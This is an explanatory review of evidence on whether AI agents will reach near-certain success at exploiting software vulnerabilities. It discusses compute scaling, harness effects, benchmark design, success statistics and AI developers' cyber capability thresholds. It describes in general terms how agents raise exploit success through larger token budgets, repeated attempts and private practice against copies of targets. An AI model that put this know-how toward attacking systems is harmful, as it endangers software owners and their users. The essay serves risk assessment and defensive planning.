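# Forecasting whether AI will exploit software vulnerabilities with near-certain success, and what could limit it

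## The forecast and the terms needed to judge it

Software exploitation means using a flaw in a program to do something the program's owner has forbidden. AI systems built on large language models can now do much of this work without human help, and they succeed more often with more computing power and better supporting software. Some people forecast that further improvements in both will push the success rate of AI-written exploits toward 100%.

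Software makers need a view on this forecast to plan how quickly they must fix flaws. AI developers need one too, because several have written a version of it into their safety rules. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of large AI developers, has compared the capability levels at which its members would add safeguards to a model or restrict it. A model reaches one of Meta's levels if it can automatically find critical, previously unknown flaws in popular, well-secured software and achieve "reliable exploitation" of them before defenders can find and patch them. OpenAI's highest level includes developing working exploits, without human involvement, for previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems. Whether a model has reached either level depends on what counts as reliable and hardened. The forum advises developers to state such assumptions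 openly, including the attacker's tools, skills and resources and the vulnerabilities in scope.

### Basic terms

Suppose a museum sells tickets online and gives each buyer a web page with a numbered receipt. The site should show a receipt only to the person who paid for it, but the programmers forgot to check this. The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that could let someone break a security rule. A request that brings up a stranger's receipt is an exploit, a working input or program that uses the vulnerability to gain something the attacker should not have. A visitor who notices the missing check but cannot guess a valid receipt number has found a vulnerability but does not have an exploit.

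Replacing the museum's consecutive receipt numbers with long random ones would be a mitigation, which makes the flaw much harder to use but doesn't remove it. Adding the missing check would be a patch, which removes the flaw. The flaw is a zero-day vulnerability until the software's maker learns of it. After disclosure or a patch, it is an N-day vulnerability, and it stays dangerous on every site whose owner has not installed the patch.

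Most of the vulnerabilities used to test AI are more serious than one that leaks a receipt. Testers usually look for arbitrary code execution, which means that an attacker can run any program they choose on the target. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, treats discovering vulnerabilities and developing exploits as separate skills and notes that a complete attack needs both. A model can be strong at one and weak at the other.

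An agent is a language model that works in a loop, in which it takes an action, reads the result and chooses the next action. The software that runs the loop is called a harness or scaffold. In the museum's case, a harness would let the model load pages, keep notes on what it had tried and start again after a failure. The token budget is the maximum amount of text the model may read and write on one task. Tokens are words or pieces of words. AI companies charge by the token, so the budget is also a measure of the task's maximum cost and, roughly, of its compute.

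### The argument in five premises

The forecast rests on five claims:

1. Success rises as agents get more compute.
2. Success rises as harnesses improve.
3. The failures that remain come from too little budget or tooling, and not from impossibility.
4. The targets in tests resemble the targets that attackers meet in the world.
5. These trends continue.

The conclusion depends on all five claims. Gains from compute and harnesses show only that the success rate is rising, and a rising rate can level off at 60% as easily as at 100%. A forecaster who gives each claim a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all five together about a 59% chance.

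To test the claim about compute, an evaluator runs the same agent on the same tasks at several budgets and checks whether success is still rising at the largest. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this with the testing company Irregular, and AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that success rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used. A plateau well below 100% would count against the claim, provided the agent used the budgets it was given. Agents often stop early, and a failure with half the tokens unused reflects the harness as much as the value of compute. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026), a study of long exploitation runs, finds that a larger budget does not ensure that an agent keeps exploring. Its researchers therefore prompted agents to continue after they had stopped, and measured what the extra work gained.

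Testing the effect of harnesses requires the reverse experiment, which holds the model fixed and changes the harness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that third parties have reportedly used scaffolding to get more cyber capability out of some models than pre-release tests had measured. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), from the consultancy Booz Allen, treats the model, harness, tools and degree of autonomy together as the real unit of risk. The premise would be weaker if harness gains shrank with each stronger model or appeared on only a few kinds of task. It would also be weaker if forecasters had counted the same gains twice. AISI could not say precisely how much of its own result came from scaffold design and how much from the models, and a forecaster who credits the same rise to both will project too steep a curve.

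The forecast depends most on the premise that every task AI agents still fail is possible, which is also the hardest premise to check. If the museum's receipt numbers have 128 random bits, an attacker who tries a billion a second needs about 10²² years to go through them all, and no plausible budget would make that search feasible. But the attacker may find a list of receipts that someone left in a public folder, so the failure of one method does not show that every other method would fail. If agents keep solving more of the remaining tasks as budgets grow, that supports the premise. Tasks that skilled humans judge unexploitable, or that every agent fails even with a very large budget, count against it.

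The evidence so far depends heavily on how researchers chose the tasks. *ExploitGym* (2026) contains 898 real vulnerabilities from the Linux kernel, ordinary application programs and V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Its creators told Epoch AI that they thought only 60–70% of the flaws permit arbitrary code execution, even with standard mitigations switched off. On that estimate, a perfect agent would score about 65%. The two best combinations in the original test, Claude Mythos Preview with Anthropic's Claude Code harness and GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex CLI, solved 157 and 120 tasks with a two-hour limit per task. They solved 17% and 13% of the full set, or about 27% and 21% of the tasks that are probably feasible.

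Mythos Preview scored 100% on another benchmark in Epoch AI's review, which consists of 405 smart contracts (programs that hold and move money on the Ethereum blockchain). Thieves had already exploited all of these contracts, so each was known to be exploitable before the test began. The score is strong evidence that the model can exploit flaws that someone has already exploited, but weak evidence that it can do so for flaws in general.

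*CyberBinGym* (2026) tries to separate the limits of agents from the limits of tasks. Its agents worked from compiled programs without the source code. They triggered the target vulnerability in most tasks, but their rate of working exploits was 64 to 79 percentage points lower. The paper then looks closely at the 22 tasks that at least one agent exploited, because those tasks are known to be exploitable. It is unclear why no agent exploited the rest. Some of those flaws may allow only a crash, and others may have been too hard for the agents of November 2026.

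The percentage could also refer to either vulnerabilities or targets, and these are different forecasts. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw, along with four false positives, in curl, a file-transfer library that people and AI tools had already audited heavily. An agent could exploit every vulnerability it had and still have no way into a program with no useful vulnerabilities left.

An evaluator can measure how closely test targets resemble real ones by switching on the protections that real systems use and seeing how far the score falls. When *ExploitGym* did this, standard defences cut success substantially but not to zero. The best evidence of resemblance would be similar scores on tests and on production systems with monitoring and staff, but few such comparisons exist. According to Axios (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, 2026), a company that sells AI security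 testing had concluded by the end of 2025 that public benchmarks were "totally saturated", meaning that models scored too near the top for the results to distinguish them. The company wanted tests that used longer attacks in environments closer to production systems and recorded what each attack cost.

Forecasters often state that their forecasts depend on current trends continuing. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) puts AI systems that automate months-long campaigns perhaps only years away "if historical progress holds", and the Frontier Model Forum describes current trendlines as set to continue. New models that land on or above a line fitted to earlier ones support this assumption. Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend on its combined index of cyber benchmarks. But such an index has no upper limit, so it can keep rising for years after a success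 rate has levelled off at 100% or at whatever share of tasks is feasible.

### Heelan's experiment and what he concluded from it

The security researcher Sean Heelan made one of the clearest cases for the forecast in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, published on 18 January 2026 (Heelan, 2026). He argued that people should start planning for a near future in which token throughput, the number of tokens a group can use over time, limits what a state or criminal group can do. Today, he said, the limit is the number of hackers it employs. He applied this to writing exploits and to breaking into networks and staying there, though he was much less confident about the network tasks. He conceded that nothing was certain, but thought it better to prepare unnecessarily than not to prepare at all.

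His evidence came from a small experiment on QuickJS, a compact JavaScript interpreter. One of his agents had found a zero-day vulnerability in it, so no public exploit existed for the models to copy. He then built agents on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and had them write exploits in six scenarios with different mitigations, constraints and goals. Each agent had ten runs of up to 30 million tokens each. Together they produced more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four.

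Most of the challenges took less than an hour, and a full 30-million-token run with Opus 4.5 cost about $30. The hardest scenario combined several strong mitigations with a sandbox, which restricts what a program can do. GPT-5.2 solved it in just over three hours using 50 million tokens. That run cost about $50, or closer to $150 including the other agents Heelan was running in parallel. He could keep solving harder tasks by spending more tokens, and his budget ran short before the models stopped making progress.

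This is good evidence that spending more compute produces more exploits, but weak evidence for near-certain success. A scenario counted as solved if any run succeeded, so the result measures coverage, the share of tasks solved at least once in a given number of attempts. Coverage can reach 100% even when most single attempts fail. Six scenarios is also a small sample. Even if they were independent draws from a wider set of tasks, a true success rate as low as 61% would produce six successes out of six one time in twenty. They were not independent, because all six shared one vulnerability in one program. Heelan's thesis is about which resource runs out first, and he did not claim a success rate near 100%. A group could be short only of tokens and still fail on many targets.

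He said exploit writing suits agents because they can search for a solution unaided in an environment that is easy to set up, and because a program can quickly check whether the finished exploit performs the forbidden action. The essay *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* makes a similar case and adds that models already contain knowledge of vast amounts of source code and the documented classes of bug. *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal* adds that an agent can improve an exploit step by step without tiring. It argues that this makes mitigations useless if they protect a program only by making the attacker's work tedious. *ExploitGym* scores dropped with standard defences on, which suggests that mitigations as a whole are not useless.

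Heelan acknowledged the limits of his experiment. QuickJS has about a tenth or less of the code of the interpreters in Chrome and Firefox, and is at least ten times simpler. His agents also found no new general way to defeat any mitigation, but used known gaps that human exploit writers also rely on. Closing those gaps would block the routes the agents used, though it is unclear from the experiment whether they would have found others.

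Heelan also distinguished work that an attacker can do offline from work that has to happen inside someone else's network. A failed attempt offline only uses up tokens, but one wrong action in a live network can alert the defenders, who may remove the intruder and end the search for good. Heelan said his results were less informative about work in live networks. As an indirect sign, he suggested watching for companies that sell agents able to take over the running of production systems entirely, where one mistake can also be irreversible. He knew of no such companies in January 2026.

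He also asked AI companies to use billions of tokens on hard targets such as the Linux kernel and Firefox, and to publish the number of exploits even if it was zero. *ExploitGym* provided harder targets within five months, but its main results came from two-hour runs, so they don't show what a very large token budget would achieve.

### The objection from frozen targets

A critic can accept all these measurements and still reject the forecast. The typical test target does not change during the test, nobody monitors it, and the agent can fail as often as its budget allows. A defended system differs in all three ways, and these differences affect the agent's ability to keep trying, which is what raises its success rate in the tests.

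Repetition shows how. Suppose that an agent succeeds in one attempt out of ten and that its attempts are independent. After ten attempts it has a 65% chance of at least one success, and after fifty a 99.5% chance. Now suppose that each failure has a one-in-five chance of alerting a defender who shuts the agent out. If *p* is the chance of success per attempt and *d* the chance that a failure ends the search, the chance of ever succeeding is *p* / (*p* + *d* − *pd*). With these numbers it is 36%, however many tokens the attacker has left. The same agent with the same skill approaches certainty on one target and stays near one chance in three on the other. (The numbers are illustrative; nobody has good estimates of *d* for real organisations.)

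Evaluators concede much of this. AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. It wrote that it could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems, because the ranges had no active defenders or defensive tooling and no penalty for actions that would set off alerts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers a model tested on hacking puzzles with a planted secret to retrieve. It states that a stronger harness would likely raise the model's scores, but also that such puzzles are at best a proxy for operations against active defenders. The same test can therefore understate a model's abilities while overstating what it would achieve in a real attack.

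Many of the available benchmarks do not include a working system. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) observes that most were made for standalone models and consist of static datasets. The review *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) warns against treating any of these capability measures as an estimate of how likely real incidents are.

Defenders can use AI as well. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) had AI agents attack and defend in the same contest, and found that the two sides performed comparably once it imposed operational constraints. The agents date from October 2025 and are several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about today's balance, but the design addresses the critic's complaint in a way that a test against an unchanging target cannot. In September 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported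 record rates of patching and no comparable rise in attacks, although the British official it covered expected AI-enabled attacks to grow.

The objection is somewhat weaker now than when AISI described those early ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into a hardened network in every completed run, so hardening alone did not stop them. But as Zorz (2026) points out in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, the models' safeguards were off and no security team was responding. The runs therefore did not test the critic's point about people who notice and respond.

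It is also much weaker where the attacker can practise in private. If anyone can install the museum's ticketing software, an agent can fail ten thousand times on its own copy, where no defender sees the failures, and use only the finished exploit against the museum. But the agent cannot practise on the museum's particular set-up, which may differ from the copy in ways that make the exploit fail where defenders can see it.

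## Deciding what full exploitation means and how to score it

People who forecast a 100% success rate can mean any of four things:

1. Agents solve every task in a test at least once, given a stated number of attempts (100% coverage).
2. Agents succeed on every attempt (a per-attempt success rate of 100%).
3. Agents can exploit every vulnerability in a product.
4. Agents can break into every organisation that an attacker chooses.

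An AI developer deciding what safeguards a model needs should look mainly at coverage, because someone who misuses the model can run it as often as they can afford and may need only one working exploit.

The per-attempt rate matters more for estimating the cost of attacks or defending a live system. If an agent succeeds once in fifty runs, the attacker pays for about fifty runs per exploit. If those runs target a live system, its defenders have about 49 failed attempts that they could notice.

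A software maker deciding which bugs in its own software to fix first needs to know how many of them AI agents can exploit. If agents could exploit nearly all of them, the maker could no longer postpone fixing bugs that seem only to crash the program.

Governments and insurers need to know how many organisations attackers could breach, which can differ greatly from the share of flaws attackers could exploit. If a company's software has fifty flaws, each with an independent 5% chance of being exploitable, there is a 92% chance that at least one is exploitable. An attacker may also be able to breach the company with a stolen password, without exploiting any flaw.

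### Levels of success

All four versions of the forecast also depend on what counts as a success. For flaws in how a program handles memory, the main subject of benchmarks such as *ExploitGym*, there are roughly five levels:

1. The agent's input makes the program run the flawed code. Often nothing visible happens.
2. The input triggers the flaw and the program crashes. This proves that the flaw is real and may let an attacker interrupt a service.
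3. The attacker gains partial control, such as the ability to read or change chosen parts of the program's memory.
4. The attacker achieves arbitrary code execution, though only with whatever permissions the program has.
5. The attacker completes the objective, for instance by copying the museum's customer records.

Success at one level is weak evidence of success at the next, because at each level an agent needs a different skill and faces different defences. An agent only needs an input that the program handles badly to crash it, but to take control it has to work out what the program's memory will contain and get past mitigations designed to prevent this. Some flaws also can't be exploited any further, because the memory they damage is useless to an attacker.

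*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) graded agents on a ladder of this kind, using 41 known flaws in V8. The eight publicly available models tested routinely reached the flawed code and triggered crashes, but only one of them, GPT-5.5, achieved arbitrary code execution, and it did so on one flaw. Mythos Preview, which was not public, achieved it on 18. A benchmark that stopped at crashes would have missed most of this difference. *CyberGym* (2025) scores agents on whether they can reproduce each of 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 software projects, so an agent could score close to 100% without writing a working exploit.

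Running code can also fall far short of completing an objective. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests of a model that OpenAI released in September 2026. Astra exploited the JavaScript engine of a common browser to run code, but the testers had switched off the sandbox that confines web content. Under ordinary settings, an attacker would need a second exploit to escape the sandbox.

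The browser test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) did include an escape from the sandbox, which took Astra 29 hours. Experts then found that the build lacked some of the protections in the official release, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its exploit to that release. Both exploits reached the same level, but the first did so on a build that ordinary users don't run.

Some attacks skip most of the levels. The visitor who reads a stranger's receipt on the museum's website never crashes anything. Astra found a flaw in an up-to-date mobile device that let an app with permission only to read text messages change or delete them. A benchmark that gave credit only for code execution would record both attacks as failures.

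### Coverage and per-attempt success

The Last Ones, a cyber range built by AISI, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, in 3 of its 10 attempts. Its per-attempt success rate was 30%, but the range counts as solved under coverage. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that a later version finished in 6 of 10 attempts. This doubled the per-attempt rate but left coverage unchanged, because the range already counted as solved.

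Ten attempts per version are too few to show that the model improved. With three successes in ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 7% to 65%. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes in twenty attempts between them, the later version would lead by at least this much about 18% of the time by chance.

The choice of measure also changes how large an improvement looks. One of Irregular's test suites has ten long attack scenarios. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, Astra, coverage (the number of scenarios solved at least once) rose by half, from six to nine, while the average success rate more than doubled, from 27% to 59%. Coverage can rise by only one more scenario on this suite, so a forecaster who tracked coverage alone would soon see a plateau even if the agents kept becoming more reliable.

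A perfect coverage score also does not rule out an agent that fails more than half the time. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on *ExploitBench*, where a vulnerability earns full credit if any of five attempts achieves arbitrary code execution. If an agent has the same chance of success, *p*, on every attempt at each of the 41 tasks, its chance of a perfect score is (1 − (1 − *p*)⁵)⁴¹, which is about 5% when *p* is 0.41. Astra's success rate per attempt is probably much higher than that, because it got full marks even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tested.

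Astra's 100% score on the 41 vulnerabilities includes one task in which it failed to exploit the assigned flaw but achieved code execution through a different historical flaw it recalled. OpenAI warned that the model's exposure to old vulnerabilities may have inflated its score. The substitute flaw is just as good for an attacker who wants to get into the program, but a software maker who wants to know whether the assigned flaw is dangerous learns only that Astra failed to exploit it in that run.

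### How many successes support a claim of 99%

Suppose that an agent breaks into a test network in 12 runs out of 12. Its observed success rate is 100%, but its true rate could be lower. If the true rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of 12 straight successes is *p*¹². This equals 5% when *p* is about 78%, so at one-sided 95% confidence, the result is compatible with a true rate as low as about 78%.

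The same calculation works for any number of runs without a failure:

| Successful runs, with no failures | Lowest true rate compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 10 | 74% |
| 12 | 78% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |
| 2,995 | 99.9% |

A claim of 99% therefore requires 299 successes in a row, or 473 runs in all if the agent fails once. The difference between 78% and 99% matters to an attacker who has to succeed several times, because the chance of five successes in a row is 29% at the lower rate and 95% at the higher one.

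These figures apply only to the kind of target tested. An agent that breaks into one network 299 times is reliable on that network, but it may have found a weakness that no other network shares. To support a claim about company networks in general, an evaluator would need 299 different networks, chosen at random from those the claim covers. The same limit applies to the hardened Zero Energy range, where two models succeeded in every completed run.

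Mythos Preview scored 100% on 405 smart contracts that thieves had already robbed. This is one of the few results with a sample large enough to support a claim of coverage above 99%, and it supports that claim only for contracts of the same kind.

### Scoring exploits in money

A success rate weights every target equally, although some are worth far more to an attacker than others. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project for Anthropic and the research training programme MATS, built a benchmark called SCONE-bench from those 405 contracts to measure how much agents would steal.

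An agent had up to an hour to find a flaw in a contract and write an exploit. It worked on a simulated copy of the blockchain, so no real money moved. A run succeeded if the agent ended with a net gain of at least 0.1 units of the blockchain's own currency. The researchers converted the gain to dollars at the exchange rate on the day of the original theft.

With eight attempts per contract, ten models together exploited 207 of the 405 contracts and took $550.1 million in simulated funds. But the models might have learned about many of these thefts in training. On contracts that thieves had robbed after the models' training data ended, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 (56%) and took up to $4.6 million. Opus 4.5 did best, exploiting 13 of 20 contracts and taking $3.7 million.

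The dollar score captures differences in skill that a success rate doesn't. On one contract, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 would each be counted as having one success, but GPT-5 took $1.12 million while Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million by attacking many more of the pools of money that the same flaw exposed.

But the score also depends heavily on a few high-value contracts. Two of the 19 contracts accounted for 92% of the money, so an agent could fail on the other 17 and still get most of the score. Opus 4.5's other twelve exploits seem to have earned only about $0.2 million together. The researchers found that the amount leading models took had doubled about every 1.3 months over the previous year, but that trend depends largely on when models first exploited the two richest contracts and how much of the money in them they took. The value of an exploit also had almost no correlation with the complexity of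 the contract's code, so a rising dollar score does not show that agents are solving harder problems.

The researchers also tested Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known vulnerabilities. Each agent found two new flaws, and the exploits were worth $3,694. Running GPT-5 once on every contract cost $3,476, which left a profit of $218. GPT-5 succeeded on about 0.07% of the contracts, but this rate is a poor measure of its skill because most of them may have had no profitable flaw. The result does show that an attacker who can search thousands of targets cheaply may make money even with a success rate near zero.

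### The levels at which AI developers act

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of cyber capability, High and Critical. A model qualifies as Critical if it can find unknown flaws and, with no human help, turn them into working exploits "of all severity levels" against many well-protected critical systems in real use. It also qualifies if someone can give it just a general goal and it then invents a new way to attack hardened targets and carries out the whole attack.

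This threshold does not specify near-certain success, because "many" is a count, not a rate. A model that broke into twenty hardened systems and failed on two hundred could arguably qualify. "All severity levels" most naturally means that the exploits include the most serious kinds, not that the model can exploit every flaw. OpenAI describes the risk more broadly than the threshold, referring to exploits "for all software" and the catastrophe that one actor could cause with them. The framework calls for halting further development at this level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards.

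OpenAI had rated its earlier models High at most. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and it paused internal uses of the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold. It released Astra two days later, saying that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm.

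OpenAI's evidence included the perfect *ExploitBench* score and a new test on 20 more recently disclosed V8 vulnerabilities. OpenAI built the new test because it worried that Astra already knew the old vulnerabilities. Astra achieved code execution on it much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two zero-days that it had found along the way. OpenAI also relied on its browser test and on a similar test in which Astra started from an ordinary user's account and gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. The experts who supervised these last two tests gave Astra no ideas.

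These results are strong, but they cover only two hardened targets. Irregular gave Astra 226 challenges on real software and hardware, with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 (38%), while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest group and did not break into any fully hardened target. The two companies may have meant different things by "hardened", and they withheld details of their targets. OpenAI also let Astra use up to 64 subagents, which are agents that work on parts of a task. Even if Astra meets the Critical threshold, it is far from succeeding on every target.

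Meta defines its levels by outcomes. According to the Frontier Model Forum's comparison, a model reaches one of them if it can automatically carry out a complete break-in at a large company that follows good security practice, such as installing every patch and requiring a second proof of identity at login. Meta's level for zero-days requires "reliable exploitation" before defenders can find and patch the flaws. An agent whose exploits worked one time in ten might meet OpenAI's definition but would probably not meet Meta's zero-day level. That level also depends on how fast defenders work, so a model could reach it and later fall below it if software makers started patching faster.

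The Forum's comparison also lists a cyber threshold for Anthropic, which covers the ability to greatly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks. But according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a commentator's reading of the company's risk assessment, Anthropic's current policy has no formal threshold of this kind. A forecaster who relies on developers to announce such crossings may therefore hear nothing from Anthropic, even if its models have that capability.

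## Measuring how success grows with compute

Most of the evidence that AI agents succeed more often with more compute comes from AISI. In a study it published with Irregular in March 2026, AISI let agents use up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular let them take up to 1,000 turns. Both organisations used tasks from their own private collections and compared models released in November 2025 with earlier ones. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the harnesses condensed earlier work as a run grew longer.

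Each doubling of the token budget raised the average success rate in AISI's tests by roughly the same number of percentage points. For about 8% of the tasks, agents succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models gained less from large budgets, and many levelled off so early that evaluators had little reason to pay for longer runs.

An attacker could easily afford these budgets, since AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. But if each doubling of tokens adds the same number of percentage points, getting close to 100% becomes very expensive. In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, or about 5.4 points per doubling. At that pace, the model would need 13 more doublings to reach 100%, or about 400 billion tokens per attempt.

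AISI said its samples were large enough to show the trend but too small to estimate success rates precisely. It also cited results suggesting that very large budgets don't help in the same way on some software engineering tasks. Those results came from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do.

### What the curves can show

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) analysed a larger set of AISI's results. Ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026 each attempted 71 cyber tasks five times, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. All ten were still improving at that limit, meaning that their success rates were rising by at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. At that minimum pace, a model with a 90% success rate would need 10 billion times as many tokens to reach 100%.

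Statisticians call an attempt that ends at the token limit a censored observation. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) explains that such an attempt shows only that the task needs more tokens than the limit allowed. If the agent had continued, it might have succeeded a minute later or not at all.

A failed attempt is better evidence of a limit if it ended for some reason other than running out of tokens. McFadyen and colleagues stopped a run when the agent gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. When agents were told whether each answer was correct, 99% of their failed runs on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, ended this way. With the same feedback on TerminalBench, whose tasks involve working at a computer's command line, 39% of failed runs ended because the agent ran out of tokens. A larger budget would directly help only the runs that ran out. The researchers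 left the cyber tasks out of this analysis, so it is unclear how many failures on those tasks more tokens could fix.

A mid-2026 follow-up, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, offers an explanation for the smooth rise in success. For 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, AISI compared the time a skilled human needs with the fewest tokens that any agent had used to solve the task. In both sets, the tokens needed rose with human time as a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. On that estimate, a task that takes a human twice as long needs between 1.6 and 2 times as many tokens. Each increase in the token budget lets agents solve slightly longer tasks, so success rises smoothly across a suite with tasks of many lengths.

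The cost of longer tasks may rise faster than those exponents imply. They would make an hour-long task 18 to 60 times as expensive as a one-minute task, but AISI also says that a one-minute task costs thousands of tokens and an hour-long one costs millions. Raising the budget twentyfold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, lengthened the tasks that leading models could complete 80% of the time by only a factor of seven, from about 2 hours to 14. By that measure, doubling the length of a task roughly triples the tokens. (The budget also affects how fast such time horizons appear to double from one model to the next.)

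The power law is also limited as evidence for the forecast because it covers only tasks that at least one agent solved. It can help predict how much compute a longer task of the same kind would need, but not whether an unsolved task is possible.

On AISI's own tasks, the best models have come close to 100% success. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a suite with six tasks that would take a human expert at least eight hours. A newer version of Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within a cap of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and solved the sixth once AISI removed the cap. These results are some of the best evidence for the forecast, but six tasks are too few to support a claim of 99% success. The suite also consists of puzzles built to be solvable, so a score of 100% is possible, whereas the highest possible score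 on a set of real flaws such as *ExploitGym* may be much lower.

### The Last Ones

AISI uses its range The Last Ones to test whether extra compute also helps in a long attack, where an agent must complete each stage to reach the next. The simulated network has about 20 computers in four separate sections, and the agent's final target is a protected database.

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million produced gains of up to 59%, apparently meaning 59% more steps completed, with no sign of a plateau. The best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 9.8 of the 32 steps with 10 million tokens, and 16 with 100 million according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. If each further tenfold increase in tokens also added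 about six steps, Opus 4.6 would need roughly 50 billion tokens to average all 32.

Mythos Preview made the first full completions in April 2026. The limit was still 100 million tokens, so the completions came from a better model rather than a larger budget. But no model that AISI had tested by mid-2026 could finish the range with fewer than 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have seen no completions.

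Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over its ten attempts. Since three attempts reached step 32, the other seven must have averaged about 18, so the typical failure came well before the end. It is hard to tell from step counts why an attempt failed. When the open-weight model GLM-5.2 stalled around step 11, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* pointed out that the model might have lacked either the skill for a particular step or the ability to sustain a long plan. More tokens might help with the second problem but would help less with the first.

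The evidence on whether progress levels off is mixed. AISI found that the first version of Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues tested the newer version and found that it levelled off before the token limit, at a high average but short of 32 steps. In an early test, GPT-5.5 finished the range in 2 of 10 attempts. The Decoder then reported AISI's view that even the best models had not plateaued. AISI later reported that GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10 attempts.

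In July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart, compared the leading models with Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder reported that the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps and the strongest completed the range in six or seven out of ten attempts. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and completed it once in ten attempts.

Even if the success rate of single long runs plateaus, an attacker could still raise the overall chance of success by starting again. If each attempt at The Last Ones has a 60% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts and a 99% chance in five.

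### Success over repeated attempts

These figures come from a formula. Suppose an agent has the same chance of success, *p*, on each attempt at a task, and the attempts are independent. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

When *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 1%, the chance of at least one success is 95% after 300 attempts and 99% after 459. At AISI's average cost of about $10 per run, 300 attempts would cost about $3,000. An attacker with a valuable target could afford that, but an evaluator who ran the task five times would probably record it as unsolved.

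If an agent has no chance of solving 15% of the tasks in a suite (*p* = 0), its coverage can't exceed 85%, however many attempts it makes. But evaluators rarely run enough attempts to tell an impossible task from a difficult one. AISI used five attempts for most of its cyber tasks. An agent with a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt has a 59% chance of failing all five.

Two agents with the same average success rate per attempt can solve very different shares of tasks when given many attempts. An agent that succeeds 1% of the time on every task will solve about 95% of the tasks within 300 attempts at each. An agent that succeeds 2% of the time on half the tasks and never on the rest has the same average, but it will solve only about 50% of them.

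The formula is based on the number of attempts, but most budgets are set in tokens, which an attacker can spend on one long run or several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two approaches on five benchmarks, none of them about hacking. At the largest budgets, ten short runs did better on average than one long run on all five benchmarks. On TerminalBench, they raised the success rate from 66% to 72%. The advantage appeared only at total budgets of 5 to 10 million tokens, because each short run needs enough tokens to make progress. On some benchmarks, the newest models did better with one long run.

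For difficult cyber tasks, an intermediate run length seems best. AISI and Irregular divided the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. As they allowed longer runs, this cost per success first fell and then rose. They expected the rise because extra tokens would eventually only prolong runs in which the agent had made a fatal error or chosen a hopeless approach. Once the cost per success starts to rise, an attacker should get more successes for the same money by starting a new run.

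### Why a mixture of tasks gives a smooth curve

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024) measured how often language models solved mathematics and coding problems when given many attempts at each. As the number of attempts grew, the negative logarithm of the average success rate fell as a power law. When success is close to 100%, this nearly equals the failure rate, so each doubling of attempts cut the failure rate by about the same fraction.

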